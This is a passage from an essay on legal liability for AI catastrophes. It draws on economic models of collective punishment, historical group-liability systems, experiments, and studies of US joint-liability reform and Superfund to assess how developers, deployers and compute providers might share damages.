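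Miceli later wrote a simpler version. Let *B* be the benefit to society of punishing the offender, *k* the cost to society of punishing one innocent person, *p* the chance that the investigation picks the right suspect, and *c* the cost of the investigation. Punishing one suspect is worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*k* − *c*

and punishing everyone is worth

*B* − (*n* − 1)*k*

Suppose an attacker used a fine-tuned model hosted by one of ten companies, and that company had skipped its safety checks. The government can't tell which company it was. Punishing the right one would be worth $100 million to society. An investigation would cost $20 million and have an 80 percent chance of identifying the right company. The table shows the net benefit of each policy.

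| Cost to society of punishing one innocent company ($ million) | Investigate, then punish one | Punish one at random | Punish all ten | Threaten all ten, with a 50 percent chance that they hand over the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.6 | 8.2 | 82 | 91 |
| 5 | 59 | 5.5 | 55 | 77.5 |
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 10 | 55 |

Punishing all ten companies is better than investigating if punishing an innocent company costs less than about $4.5 million. If the threat has a 50% chance of making the companies hand over the culprit, that limit rises to about $9.3 million. Miceli and Segerson warn that people who want to escape punishment have a reason to hand over somebody, guilty or not. The figures in the last column therefore apply only if the companies must also supply convincing evidence.

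These figures measure the value of giving a past offender the punishment it deserves. If the aim is to deter future offences, investigation looks better. A $20 million fine on each of ten companies deters a potential offender about as much as a $25 million fine on a single suspect, if investigators identify the offender correctly 80 percent of the time. But the group fine takes $180 million from innocent companies, compared with an average of $5 million for the individual fine. Miceli and Segerson find that punishing one suspect is the better way to deter when an authority can investigate and set its fines freely.

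The result changes when the offender can't pay a higher fine. Suppose the careless company would save $18 million by skipping the checks and owns only $20 million. With an 80 percent chance of being identified, it expects to lose at most $16 million, so it skips them. If the government would take $20 million from each of the ten companies, the careless company is certain to lose the money, so it does the checks. Group punishment deters more here because the certainty of the fine makes up for the limit on its size.

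### How many people to punish

In *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, Dillbary and Miceli (2023) let the authority choose both the penalty and how many people to punish. In their example, one of 200 protesters has smashed a shop window, causing $500 of damage. The police could fine all 200 protesters $500 each, 50 chosen at random $2,000 each, or one chosen at random $100,000. Each protester's expected fine is $500 in all three cases, so the deterrent is the same.

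The protesters' wealth limits the police's options. If nobody can pay more than $2,000, the police have to fine at least 50 people. If nobody can pay more than $400, the threat is too weak even if the police fine everyone.

Dillbary and Miceli aim to explain collective punishment, not to recommend it. They show that an authority that cares only about deterrence, and treats fines on innocent people as costless, will never pay for an investigation. If the authority counts the harm to innocent people, it should punish fewer people more severely, until only one suspect is left or the penalty can't go any higher. They worry that real authorities tend to ignore this harm when it falls on an unpopular minority.

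All three fines bring in $100,000 for a $500 window if everyone pays. Dillbary and Miceli point out that adding people to a civil case reduces what each can expect to pay, but one person's criminal penalty doesn't reduce another's. If a government splits a $100 million fine among ten companies, each faces a loss of $10 million. If it fines each company $100 million, the threat is ten times stronger, but the nine innocent companies pay $900 million in total.

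### Villagers, households and merchants

Medieval England had few officials who could catch criminals, so it made neighbours responsible for bringing them to court. Under this system, called frankpledge, men belonged to groups called tithings, which often had ten members but sometimes covered a whole locality. If a member committed a crime and escaped, the others owed a fine. Members knew one another and could chase a fugitive, and the group's leaders could sometimes pay the local lord to remove a troublesome man. The leaders, who were usually richer, covered the fine when the others couldn't.

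Court records of the fines show that the system operated and that tithings often failed to produce the accused member, but not how many crimes it prevented. Dillbary and Miceli quote a 1910 history by William Morris, which says that by 1285 the usual fine of half a mark had lost much of its value and no longer moved people to capture a neighbour with whom they often sympathised. That year Edward I made the inhabitants of whole districts, called hundreds, responsible for robberies if they failed to produce the robbers. The larger group could pay more in total, but each inhabitant owed less and so had less reason to help catch the robbers.

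China's baojia system covered far more people. The minister Wang Anshi introduced it in the 1070s, and the Qing dynasty later organised households in units of ten, a hundred and a thousand. Each household had to display a list of its residents. Neighbours had to report crimes and suspicious strangers, and the authorities could punish them for keeping quiet. Neighbours could see much of what went on next door but could do little about a powerful family or an armed gang.

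Hsiao Kung-chuan's *Rural China* (1960), a history of Qing control of the countryside, found that the system seldom worked as intended. Registers were often inaccurate, and the headmen had little standing. Japan's colonial government in Taiwan made a version of baojia work much better after 1898, but it also put police officers in charge of the headmen. As with Grameen's loan officers, the effect of shared liability is hard to separate from that of closer official supervision.

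Medieval merchants are a more encouraging example. The economic historian Avner Greif argues that shared liability helped strangers from different towns trade on credit. If a merchant failed to pay a debt abroad, the creditor's town could seize goods from the debtor's fellow townsmen when they came to trade. A royal charter from around the 1130s let Londoners who were owed unpaid debts seize property in the city from people of the debtor's borough, village or county. Those whose goods were seized could then sue the debtor in their home court, which could seize his property. Boerner and Ritschl, cited by Dillbary and Miceli, write that this liability gave merchants a strong incentive to form guilds, control who joined, and monitor members.

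Charters, treaties and court cases show that many towns used this system and took it seriously. But they provide no comparison with similar towns that traded without it, so its effect on cheating is uncertain. Greif argues that the growth of trade eventually undermined it. As towns grew, merchants knew less about one another, and a cheat could more easily lie about where he came from. Richer merchants also had less to gain from guaranteeing poorer ones, much like the established borrowers who outgrew group loans. England restricted the practice in 1275.

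The merchants' own court could make the culprit pay, an advantage AI firms lack. A developer can cut off a deployer, but it has no comparable power over an attacker, who may not own anything worth seizing.

In *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, the legal historian Adriaan Lanni argues that the aim of encouraging peer monitoring explains only a small subset of Athenian collective sanctions, mainly penalties on whole boards of magistrates, who could watch one another's work. Most of the others were meant to deter the wrongdoer directly. Under Athenian law, for example, a man who owed money to the state passed the debt and the loss of his civic rights on to his sons. The sons could hardly have prevented the debt, but a father might have paid it to spare them. The long history of collective punishment is therefore weaker evidence for peer monitoring than it first appears.

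### Testing collective sanctions in the laboratory

Chapkovski and Han's experiment tested whether people discipline one another when they share a penalty. The 108 participants played in groups of three for 15 rounds. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to every member, so contributing helped the group but cost the player half of what they put in.

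In about a third of the rounds, a computer checked whether everyone in the group had contributed at least 11 tokens. Under individual sanctions, a player who had given less lost 7 tokens. Under collective sanctions, all three members lost 7 tokens if any one of them had given less. In some groups, players could also punish one another, paying one token for every two they took away.

Without this peer punishment, players contributed an average of 8.2 tokens under individual sanctions and 8.1 under collective sanctions. With it, they contributed 11.4 under individual sanctions and 10.0 under collective ones. Collective sanctions therefore fell further behind when players could discipline one another, which is the opposite of what Levinson's argument would predict.

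The second difference is less solid than it looks, because it comes from only 19 groups. A regression that allowed for repeated choices by the same people showed no significant overall effect of collective sanctions. The fine was also too small to influence a selfish player under either rule, since contributing 11 tokens cost 5.5 and the fine averaged about 2.3. The computer identified every offender for free, so the players had no inside knowledge to offer, although such knowledge is a large part of the case for punishing a group.

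Most participants considered collective sanctions unfair, and those who did contributed less. In an unpublished experiment that Chapkovski and Han describe, Dickson gave one player the power to punish the rest as a group. Cooperation rose slightly and briefly when that player gained from the group's success, and fell when the player's interests conflicted with the group's. People may tolerate collective punishment from someone who shares their interests.

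Collective sanctions have also failed to keep people honest. Villeval and co-authors ran an experiment in which all members of a group, including the honest ones, could be penalized if the group lied too much. Most participants earned less than they would have if everyone had told the truth. Small groups triggered the penalty less often than large ones.

### House demolitions during the second intifada

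*Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It examines the Israeli army's demolition of Palestinian homes between 2000 and 2005. In punitive demolitions, the army destroyed the homes of suicide attackers and of others it suspected or had convicted of involvement in violence. In precautionary demolitions, it destroyed houses because of their location, for example to clear a buffer zone, regardless of what the owners had done.

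Punitive demolitions reduced the number of suicide attackers from the same district in the following month. An increase of about two demolitions, which was one standard deviation, lowered the number by 11.7 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in precautionary demolitions raised it by 48.7 percent. (The percentages don't compare the effects of a single house, because the army carried out far more precautionary demolitions at a time.)

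Benmelech and colleagues compared changes within each district over time, so permanent differences between violent and peaceful districts can't explain the results. The evidence is stronger for punitive demolitions than for precautionary ones. The data on punitive demolitions cover 628 houses over the whole period, and the effect held up when the researchers controlled for curfews, killings and economic conditions. The data on precautionary demolitions cover only 2004 and 2005, when there were 28 suicide attackers, and nearly all of those demolitions took place in the Gaza Strip.

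Benmelech and colleagues call the punitive demolitions "selective", but the attackers were usually dead by then and their relatives lost the home, so the policy was still a collective sanction on a small group closely connected to the culprit. It could have deterred attacks by leading families to monitor their relatives, and Israeli officials reported that some families had contacted the army to stop a relative's attack. It could equally have worked because attackers cared about what happened to their families. The study can't separate these explanations, and only monitoring would apply to companies whose models a stranger has misused.

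The deterrent effect of punitive demolitions faded after a month and didn't spread to neighbouring districts. The study couldn't measure other kinds of attack, which might have increased. In 2005, Israel suspended the demolitions after a military committee doubted that the deterrence was worth the hostility they caused, but it later resumed them.

The contrast between the two kinds of demolition still suggests that a shared penalty is more likely to backfire when people can't see what they could have done to avoid it. A government that fined every AI company after an attack, including those with no connection to the model, would be closer to the precautionary demolitions. I would expect resentful companies to respond with lawsuits and lobbying rather than violence.

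### Silence, resistance and carelessness

A group facing punishment may decide to protect the culprit. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He didn't know who had injured him, and the doctors and nurses wouldn't say. California's supreme court let him sue all of them, partly to make them talk. At the trial that followed, they testified that they had seen nothing, and the judge held them liable without finding out who had caused the injury.

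Saul Levmore, another law professor, suggested threatening each member of such a group with a penalty larger than the victim's whole loss. If the injury cost $500 and everyone faced a $600 penalty, the culprit could save $100 by confessing and paying the $500. Miceli notes that the plan punishes innocent people heavily if nobody confesses. The culprit may also guess that no court would actually impose the penalty.

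Miceli also argues that members of a large group may not know who committed an offence, while members of a small one probably know but may be too loyal to tell. Miceli concludes that collective punishment might get the most information out of medium-sized groups that don't stay together for long. This conflicts with the evidence from group lending, where small groups with lasting ties seemed to do well. Lasting ties may help members to prevent an offence but make them less willing to report it afterwards. A cloud provider that has worked with a developer for years might press it hard to improve its safeguards, but say as little as possible after an attack.

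Companies can also avoid finding out about wrongdoing. Miceli cites Jennifer Arlen's work on companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Such a company may police its employees less, because an internal investigation that uncovers a crime makes the company more likely to be punished. An AI firm in the same position might delete its usage logs after a week. A law could counter this by requiring firms to keep the logs and imposing a separate penalty for destroying them.

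The group may also turn against the authority. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn modelled how shared penalties lead members to control one another's behaviour, and showed that this control can support resistance as well as compliance. Suppose a new rule costs each of ten companies $3 million to follow, and a breach by any one of them costs all ten $5 million. If they could defeat the rule in court for $1 million each, they would do better to press one another to join the lawsuit than to comply.

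Finally, members may stop taking care because they expect to pay whatever they do. Suppose each of ten companies has a 10 percent chance of a safety failure in a given year unless it takes precautions, and if any company fails, all ten are fined $20 million each. A company that eliminates its own risk still has a 61 percent chance of being fined for another company's failure. Its precautions save it about $775,000 a year on average, compared with $2 million if it paid only for its own failures. With a hundred companies, the saving would be about $59.

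This last problem is much smaller for catastrophes because they are rare. If each of the ten companies had a 0.1 percent chance of causing one, its precautions would save it 99 percent of what they would save under individual punishment. Collective fines for everyday incidents would weaken the companies' incentives far more.

### Dillbary's case against collective liability

In *The Case Against Collective Liability*, Dillbary (2021) argues that holding a group liable when it may include innocent people commonly weakens members' reasons to monitor and take precautions. It also commonly leads those who know the culprit to keep quiet, lie, or agree with the others on a false story. Dillbary adds that group liability can help service providers such as doctors engage in harmful practices, and proposes a reform that would avoid the need to identify the culprit.

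Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard tested part of this argument in laboratory experiments. They found that group liability could encourage people to cause harm, and to do so with as many others as possible, because each additional person reduced everyone's share of the damages. The finding fits civil liability better than the fines in the protest example, which don't fall for each person as the group grows.

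The argument is strongest where nobody can prove who caused the harm, as in *Ybarra*. Firms in the AI supply chain often differ because they have a right of contribution. A developer that can prove the deployer ignored repeated warnings may recover part of what it paid, so it has a financial reason to speak up. That reason disappears if the deployer has no money, or if the developer's own records would look worse.

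A legislature can also reward the first firm to come forward. Competition authorities do this with cartels, often by waiving the fine for the first member to confess. For AI firms, a reduced share of the damages might be enough, as long as the victims could collect the difference from someone else. Requiring evidence that investigators can check would be safer, since a firm that only had to accuse somebody would have good reason to accuse a rival.

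Dillbary's *Tortfest* (2013) argues that diluting liability can sometimes make society better off. For instance, three companies might each gain $40 million from a shared project that causes $100 million in damage. The project produces a net gain of $20 million, but no company would join if it expected to pay for all the damage. This is a reasonable defence of sharing liability for routine harms, but it is much less convincing for catastrophic misuse, where a company may gain millions from a release that puts thousands of lives at risk.

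### Is it fair to companies?

The main moral objection to collective punishment is that it makes people suffer for something they didn't do and may not have been able to prevent. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids collective punishment of civilians under occupation. Ordinary opinion is less consistent, and *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* reports experiments in which people were more willing to punish a whole group when it seemed tightly knit. The public might see "the AI companies" as one such group, although a chatbot maker may know nothing about what its competitors release.

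The objection that collective punishment is wrongful is weaker for companies than for villagers. A fine doesn't imprison anyone, and a company's owners chose to invest in a profitable business with known risks. If the law was already in force when they invested, they could have planned for the expected cost. Miceli describes a similar argument from Levinson about insurance, that nobody is wrongfully punished when each member pays a premium that matches the risk they add.

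There is also a philosophical case for holding a company itself responsible. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups are moral agents in their own right, whose responsibility is more than the sum of their members'. A developer with a board, a safety policy and a way of making decisions could plausibly qualify. But the AI industry as a whole makes no decisions, so the argument doesn't support punishing one company for what another did.

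Companies don't agree to any penalty the government later invents just by joining an industry, any more than the 200 protesters did by choosing to attend the protest. Fining a company also hurts employees who lose their jobs, customers who pay higher prices, and pension funds that own its shares. A careful start-up could go bankrupt because of a competitor's mistake while the competitor survives.

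I think the fairest test is whether the company could have done something about the offence, which Levinson's argument also requires. A developer that ignored a deployer's missing safeguards could have acted, so making it share the loss is closer to punishing its own failure than to punishing an innocent bystander. Fining a company that had no contract with the culprit, couldn't see its system and had no way to stop it would be unfair and wouldn't produce any monitoring.

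## What happened when US states limited joint liability

The most direct evidence on joint and several liability comes from American states that restricted it, since group loans and collective punishments only resemble the rule. In the mid-1980s, liability insurance became very expensive, and businesses blamed lawsuits. State legislatures responded with "tort reform", a set of laws that limit who can sue for an injury and how much they can collect. Marchand (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?*, counts 37 states that had abolished or significantly changed joint liability by 2012.

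If joint liability makes people watch one another, accidents should have become more common when states removed it. Most of the reforms came between 1985 and 1992, but states adopted them in different years, so researchers can compare a state that had just changed its rule with others that hadn't yet.

### What the states changed

Few states entirely replaced joint liability with a rule that each defendant owes only its own share of the damages. Colorado came close in 1986, when it barred joint liability for all damages, according to *Joint and Several Liability Reform*, a page by ATRA, which campaigns for such laws. A year later the state restored joint liability for people who had deliberately acted together. California kept joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but each defendant there owes only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering, according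 to the White and Williams survey.

Many other states kept joint liability only for defendants whose share of the blame exceeded a threshold, usually 50 percent. Texas set its threshold at 10 percent in 1988 and raised it to 50 percent in 1995.

In the $60 billion example, no firm is more than 40 percent responsible, so a 50 percent threshold would make all four severally liable and leave the victims with $31.05 billion. Under the 25 percent threshold that Hawaii and Illinois chose, the developer and the fine-tuner would be liable for the full damages, and the victims could take all of the developer's $40 billion. But the compute provider would still owe only $6 billion of its $100 billion, and the victims would recover $47.05 billion in total. Thresholds protect rich defendants with a small share of the blame, as their supporters intended.

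### Counting accidental deaths

After concluding that theory couldn't predict the effect of these reforms, Carvell and colleagues carried out the most thorough study of them. They used every American death certificate from 1981 to 2004 to calculate each state's yearly rate of accidental death. On average, about 97,000 Americans died in accidents each year over that period.

They excluded two large groups of deaths, those on the road and those from drug overdoses. States were changing their drunk-driving and car insurance laws in the same years, which could have affected road deaths. Overdoses seldom lead to lawsuits, so liability rules should hardly affect them. That left about 52,000 deaths a year, a quarter of them from falls and most of the rest from causes such as suffocation, drowning and fire. Lawsuits over such accidents often involve several parties. In a 1992 survey of large counties,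 55 percent of suits over unsafe premises, defective products and miscellaneous injuries named at least two defendants.

The researchers then estimated an equation of this form for state *s* in year *t*:

ln(death rate*ₛₜ*) = *b* × reform*ₛₜ* + controls*ₛₜ* + year*ₜ* + state*ₛ* + (trend*ₛ* × *t*) + error*ₛₜ*

The reform variable is 1 if the state has restricted joint liability and 0 if it hasn't. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the death rate, *b* is roughly the percentage change in the death rate that goes with reform. The controls include income, unemployment, age, alcohol consumption and hospital beds. The year term captures changes that affected the whole country, and the state term captures lasting differences between states.

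The trend term matters most because it gives each state its own trend, which removes steady declines that were already under way before reform. If a state's death rate was already falling one percentage point a year faster than the national rate, its average over the five years after reform would be about 5 percent lower than over the five years before, relative to other states, even if the reform did nothing.

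Carvell and colleagues estimated that reform reduced the death rate by 2.8 percent. If every state had reformed, there would have been about 1,433 fewer deaths a year (95 percent confidence interval roughly 460 to 2,400). The table shows this estimate and the main checks.

| Deaths or period examined | Estimated change after reform | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents except cars and overdoses | −2.8% | ±1.9 |
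| Same, allowing for other tort reforms | −3.4% | ±1.7 |
| Same, only deaths outside hospitals | −4.4% | ±3.6 |
| Children aged 0 to 5 | −5.9% | ±5.2 |
| Ages 6 to 17 | −4.0% | ±6.4 |
| Ages 18 to 64 | −0.9% | ±2.4 |
| Ages 65 and over | −4.4% | ±2.4 |
| Reforms more than five years old | −4.6% | ±2.6 |
| The two years before a reform | −0.5% | ±2.3 |
| Car accidents | +1.6% | ±2.6 |
| Drug overdoses | −0.5% | ±18.8 |

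Several of these checks support the result. Deaths didn't fall noticeably in the two years before a reform, so accidents probably weren't already declining for some other reason. The effect also grew in the years after a reform, which makes sense if landlords and businesses took time to learn the new rule. Deaths outside hospitals fell at least as much as the rest, which suggests that better treatment of the injured wasn't the main cause.

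The overdose result is weaker evidence than Carvell and colleagues suggest. They present the lack of any effect on overdoses as a sign that nothing else was driving down deaths in the reforming states, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with a fall of almost a fifth. The result for car accidents is more useful.

Most of the people saved were elderly. National reform would have prevented between 1,033 and 1,146 deaths a year among people aged 65 and over, compared with about 130 among young children. It would have had almost no effect on deaths among people of working age, so the extra care probably didn't come from employers. The researchers suspect it came from landlords and others who can prevent falls.

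The three economists narrowed this conclusion in the version they published in 2012. The working paper found that joint liability reform reduced fatal accidents, while the published article, as quoted by Marchand, found that it reduced "important categories of fatal accidents". The two versions also differ on another reform, which lets injurers subtract what the victim's own insurance has paid from the damages they owe. The working paper found that this reform increased deaths by 4.5 percent, which would be good evidence that people take less care when they expect to pay less, and that joint liability reform was a special case. But according to Marchand, the published article found no significant effect for any reform except joint liability reform.

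*Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that comparisons like these can also mislead when an effect grows over time, because states that reformed early are part of the comparison group for states that reform later. If deaths in the early states are still falling, a later reform looks less effective than it is. The true effect could therefore be larger than 2.8 percent, although the separate state trends make the direction of the error hard to predict.

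### Why an earlier study found no effect

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, studied eight tort reforms with similar data for 1981 to 2000. In their main model, deaths were 2.1 percent higher after joint liability reform, plus or minus about 2.4 percentage points, so they could not distinguish the effect from zero. A simple comparison over time also points towards more deaths. In the typical reforming state, the death rate fell by 1.2 percent in the year before the reform, then rose by 1.1 percent from that year to the year after the reform.

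The two studies treated overdoses differently, and Carvell and colleagues consider this the most important reason their results differ. Rubin and Shepherd left out car accidents but kept overdoses, which were rising quickly by the 1990s. In an average year, overdoses killed about 3 people per 100,000, and the other accidents killed 17. A 2.8 percent fall in deaths from the other accidents would therefore be offset if overdose deaths happened to rise by 16 percent in the same states.

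The other main difference is that Rubin and Shepherd left state trends out of their main model and included them only as a check. With trends, their estimate for joint liability changes from a 2.1 percent rise to a 1.4 percent fall, plus or minus 2.4. That range includes the later study's 2.8 percent fall, so the results don't really contradict each other once both studies allow for trends. Carvell and colleagues also corrected errors in earlier lists of which state had passed which law and when.

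A result that changes direction with a reasonable change in the model deserves only moderate confidence. Another of Rubin and Shepherd's checks, which allowed for death rates influencing which states pass reforms, implied that joint liability reform cut deaths by about a third. That is far too large an effect to be plausible for a rule about dividing damages. There is fairly good evidence that limiting joint liability didn't cause a large increase in ordinary fatal accidents, but the evidence on whether the reforms saved lives is weaker.

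### Taking the penniless party to court

These results fit poorly with the usual theory. Kornhauser and Revesz's landfill example, described earlier, implies that a careless firm that can pay will take less care once it owes only its own share. They made no such general prediction for cases where some parties can't pay, but a fall in deaths is still surprising.

Carvell and colleagues explain it by what a rich defendant gains from bringing a poor one into the case. Suppose a tenant falls on a broken staircase and suffers a $500,000 loss. The landlord is rich, the handyman who botched the repair has $2,000, and a jury would blame them equally. Under joint liability, the landlord pays the whole $500,000. The landlord could recover at most $2,000 from the handyman, which wouldn't cover the cost of suing him, so the handyman may never appear in court.

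Once the landlord owes only its own share, proving the handyman's fault saves it $250,000. The handyman still can't pay, but now he has to answer questions, miss work and perhaps hire a lawyer. If he expects that, he has a reason to fix the stairs properly. This incentive comes at the expense of the tenant, who recovers $252,000 instead of the full loss.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Death certificates don't record who sued whom, so the study can't show that more poor defendants ended up in court or that they became more careful. Rubin and Shepherd suggest other ways tort reform might prevent deaths. Lower liability costs can make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and people who expect less compensation may take better care of themselves. The fact that deaths outside hospitals also fell doesn't rule out either explanation.

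The same incentive would exist in the AI supply chain. Under several liability, the developer in the $60 billion case would save $600 million for every percentage point of blame it shifted to the fine-tuner. Under joint and several liability with reallocation, shifting blame would save it nothing, because it would lose all of its $40 billion either way. Several liability would therefore give the developer a strong reason to keep records of how its fine-tuners behave.

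But those records would do little to make the fine-tuner more careful. The handyman mainly fears the trouble of a lawsuit he would otherwise have avoided. After a catastrophe, the police, the victims and Congress would investigate the fine-tuner under either liability rule, and it would stand to lose its $50 million. If the fine-tuner was anonymous, the developer would have nobody to sue.

### Doctors, hospitals and drug makers

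Medicine provides relevant evidence because hospitals and doctors work together, as firms in a supply chain do. A hospital usually has more money than the doctor who made a mistake, so under joint liability a victim may collect mainly from the hospital. When a state ends joint liability, doctors pay more of their own share.

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) studied American births from 1989 to 2001 and found that joint liability reform reduced caesarean sections and complications of labour and delivery, while caps on damages for pain and suffering increased both. Doctors therefore seem to have responded to what they personally expected to pay, not just to the total liability in the system. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* (Cardoso, Zarin and colleagues, 2017) summarises a later study by Iizuka (2013), in which preventable complications also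 fell after joint liability reform. The review didn't grade the quality of the studies it covered.

A study of heart patients is less helpful because it did not measure the effect of joint liability reform separately. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly limited damages reduced hospital spending by 5 to 9 percent without substantially affecting deaths or complications. Carvell and colleagues cite the study as evidence that joint liability reform reduced deaths, but Kessler and McClellan grouped that reform with other "indirect" ones, such as limits on lawyers' fees.

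The births study suggests a risk in making one rich firm pay for everyone. Complications fell when doctors had to bear more of their own liability, even though a hospital can supervise its doctors far more easily than a cloud company can supervise a fine-tuner. If a large AI deployer expected victims to collect from the model's developer, it might take less care with its own users. The developer's right to contribution from the deployer should prevent this, but only if the deployer can pay and the developer uses the right.

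The supply chain for drugs is closer to the one for AI, because a national company makes the product and a local professional decides who gets it. In *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why a higher risk of punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) seemed to increase prescriptions in some states. They argue that one state is too small a part of the market to change how a national drug company behaves. If the state moves liability from its doctors to the company, the company behaves much as before, while the doctors have less to fear and prescribe more.

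The same thing could happen if a small state passed the ARCH Act, which exempts deployers, and victims there stopped suing them. The effect would be weaker for catastrophes than for everyday drug injuries, because a single attack in a small state could cost a developer everything it has.

### Harms too rare to count

None of these studies covers anything like catastrophic misuse. American death statistics record terrorist killings as homicides, so the counts of accidental deaths exclude the victims of the September 11 attacks. People do not seek out the hazards that cause accidents, but an attacker looks for the AI firm with the weakest safeguards. One careless fine-tuner can therefore matter more than a small average improvement among the other firms.

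The method also depends on having many deaths to compare. Suppose a country has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and a change in its liability rule doubles that to 2 percent. The chance of getting through 24 years without a catastrophe would fall only from 79 to 62 percent. That outcome would be likely under either rule, so researchers would learn very little from it about which rule was safer.

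Most of the defendants in these accidents could also pay, or had insurers who could. In a catastrophe, even the developer may run out of money. Joint liability would then leave the compute provider liable for most of what the developer couldn't pay, and several liability would remove that extra liability. Ordinary accidents, such as a fall on the stairs, have no real counterpart to the compute provider.

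The average change in death rates also combines two kinds of accident. Korsten and colleagues report that economists generally favour joint liability where one party is well placed to control another, such as a main contractor and its subcontractors, and proportionate liability where the parties act independently. Total deaths could have fallen even if reform made main contractors supervise less, as long as it made independent parties take enough extra care. A developer that hosts a fine-tuner's model is in much the same position as a main contractor, so the average may be a poor guide to how it would respond.

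### Superfund

Superfund, the 1980 federal law on toxic waste sites, involves much larger sums. It makes the owners and operators of a polluted site liable for the cleanup, along with companies that sent waste there and some that transported it. Liability is strict, and it is joint and several when the harm can't reasonably be divided. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted that the harm at a California site was divisible, so two railroads that had leased out part of the land owed only 9 percent of the cost.

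Superfund's effect on how careful companies were is hard to measure, because the law applied to the whole country at once and covered waste that companies had dumped decades earlier, which it could not deter. Researchers have learned more from later legal changes that affected only some companies.

One such change followed *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder in some parts of the country to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent. The subsidiaries appear to have invested less in controlling pollution, and they weren't producing more. This agrees with Bellon's finding, described earlier, that pollution rose when banks became less liable for their borrowers.

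Pollution increased when the law stopped making parent companies and lenders pay, while accidental deaths fell when it stopped making rich defendants pay other defendants' shares of the damages. Much of the difference is probably due to how far those made to pay could control whoever caused the harm. A parent company can order its subsidiary to install a filter, and a bank can refuse the next loan, but a landlord may have little influence over a contractor it hires once.

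Marchand's own master's essay, however, finds that companies released significantly less hazardous waste after states limited joint liability. The state reforms did not change federal Superfund liability, so any effect would have to come from private pollution lawsuits, which are a small part of what a polluter has to worry about. The finding needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

Joint liability can also make buyers avoid polluted land altogether. *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land* (Sigman, 2010) compared cities under different state cleanup laws. Joint and several liability lowered the price of industrial land and left more of it vacant in central cities. Strict liability had no detectable effect on either. Buyers apparently worried more about paying for a previous owner's pollution than for their own. Compute providers might similarly avoid unfamiliar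 AI companies if they expected to have to pay for harm those companies caused.

### Settling and suing under joint liability

Critics of Superfund have long complained that joint liability mainly benefits lawyers. Kornhauser and Revesz show that, in theory, it can make settlements easier or harder, depending on whether the defendants are likely to win or lose together. Their earlier example involves a $100 claim against two equally responsible firms, each with a 50 percent chance of losing. The analysis here assumes that any settlement reduces the amount the victim can still claim.

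If the two outcomes are independent, the victim expects to win $75 in court and so wants $37.50 from each firm. But once one firm has settled for that amount, the other faces a 50 percent chance of owing the remaining $62.50, or $31.25 on average, so it would rather go to court. If the firms are certain to win or lose together, the victim expects only $50 in court and so wants $25 from each. Once one firm has paid $25, the other faces a 50 percent chance of owing $75, or $37.50 on average, so it is eager to settle too.

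*Incentives to Settle under Joint and Several Liability* (Chang and Sigman, 2000) tested the theory on Superfund cases and found that joint liability didn't discourage settlements and may have encouraged them. After an AI catastrophe, the firms would partly win or lose together, since they would all benefit if the court decided that the model hadn't really helped the attacker. But a compute provider could also argue that it knew nothing about its customer. That defence wouldn't help the developer, and it would give the provider more reason to refuse to settle.

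Legal costs can be very high even when most cases settle. In *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), Acton and Dixon found that insurers spent about 88 percent of their Superfund money on lawyers and other transaction costs, largely in disputes with their own customers over what their policies covered. A handful of very large industrial companies spent about 21 percent of theirs on transaction costs.

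Some of the cost came from defendants suing one another. At a landfill in Pennsylvania, the companies that the government had sued brought claims against others, and eventually hundreds of small businesses, including a restaurant, faced claims. This qualifies the story of the landlord and the handyman, because under joint liability a rich defendant has no reason to pursue someone with no money but has good reason to pursue a large number of people who each have a little. In 2002, Congress exempted many of those who had contributed very small amounts of waste.

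A developer facing claims for $60 billion could seek contribution from thousands of deployers, most of which would not have known that an attacker was using the model. The ARCH Act largely avoids this by exempting deployers from joint liability. A law that did make them jointly liable could limit the lawsuits by allowing contribution claims only against deployers whose own product the attacker had used.

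## Making rival firms cover one another's unpaid losses

Under Friedman's plan for shared residual liability, frontier developers would cover a competitor's unpaid damages from a catastrophe they had no part in. Friedman expects this to make them watch one another. The plan would go further than Superfund, which can charge a restaurant for a landfill only if the landfill took its rubbish. American nuclear plants and insurance companies already pay for one another's failures in much this way, and their experience is a partial test of the idea.

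### Why a firm ignores losses it can't pay

Friedman's first concern is that no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects a firm's behaviour. Ideally, as described earlier, a firm would keep spending on care until its last dollar reduced the expected harm by a dollar. But if the firm's assets, *w*, are smaller than the harm, and it cares only about its average costs, it stops spending under strict liability when

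−*p*′(*x*) × *w* = 1

where *x* is its yearly spending on care and *p*′(*x*) is the change in the chance of an accident when it spends one more dollar. It takes as much care as it would if the harm were only *w*.

In the earlier examples, the chance of catastrophe started at 1 percent, and each $100 million a year spent on care cut it by two-fifths. For a $300 billion loss, the best amount to spend is about $534 million a year, which lowers the chance to 0.065 percent. A firm with $100 billion spends about $319 million a year and leaves the chance at 0.196 percent, three times as high.

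The firm may also launch products that aren't worth the risk. It expects to spend about $515 million a year on care and liability, so it would launch a model that earned $600 million. But even with ideal care, the precautions and expected harm would cost society about $730 million, so the launch would be worthwhile only if other people gained at least $130 million from the model.

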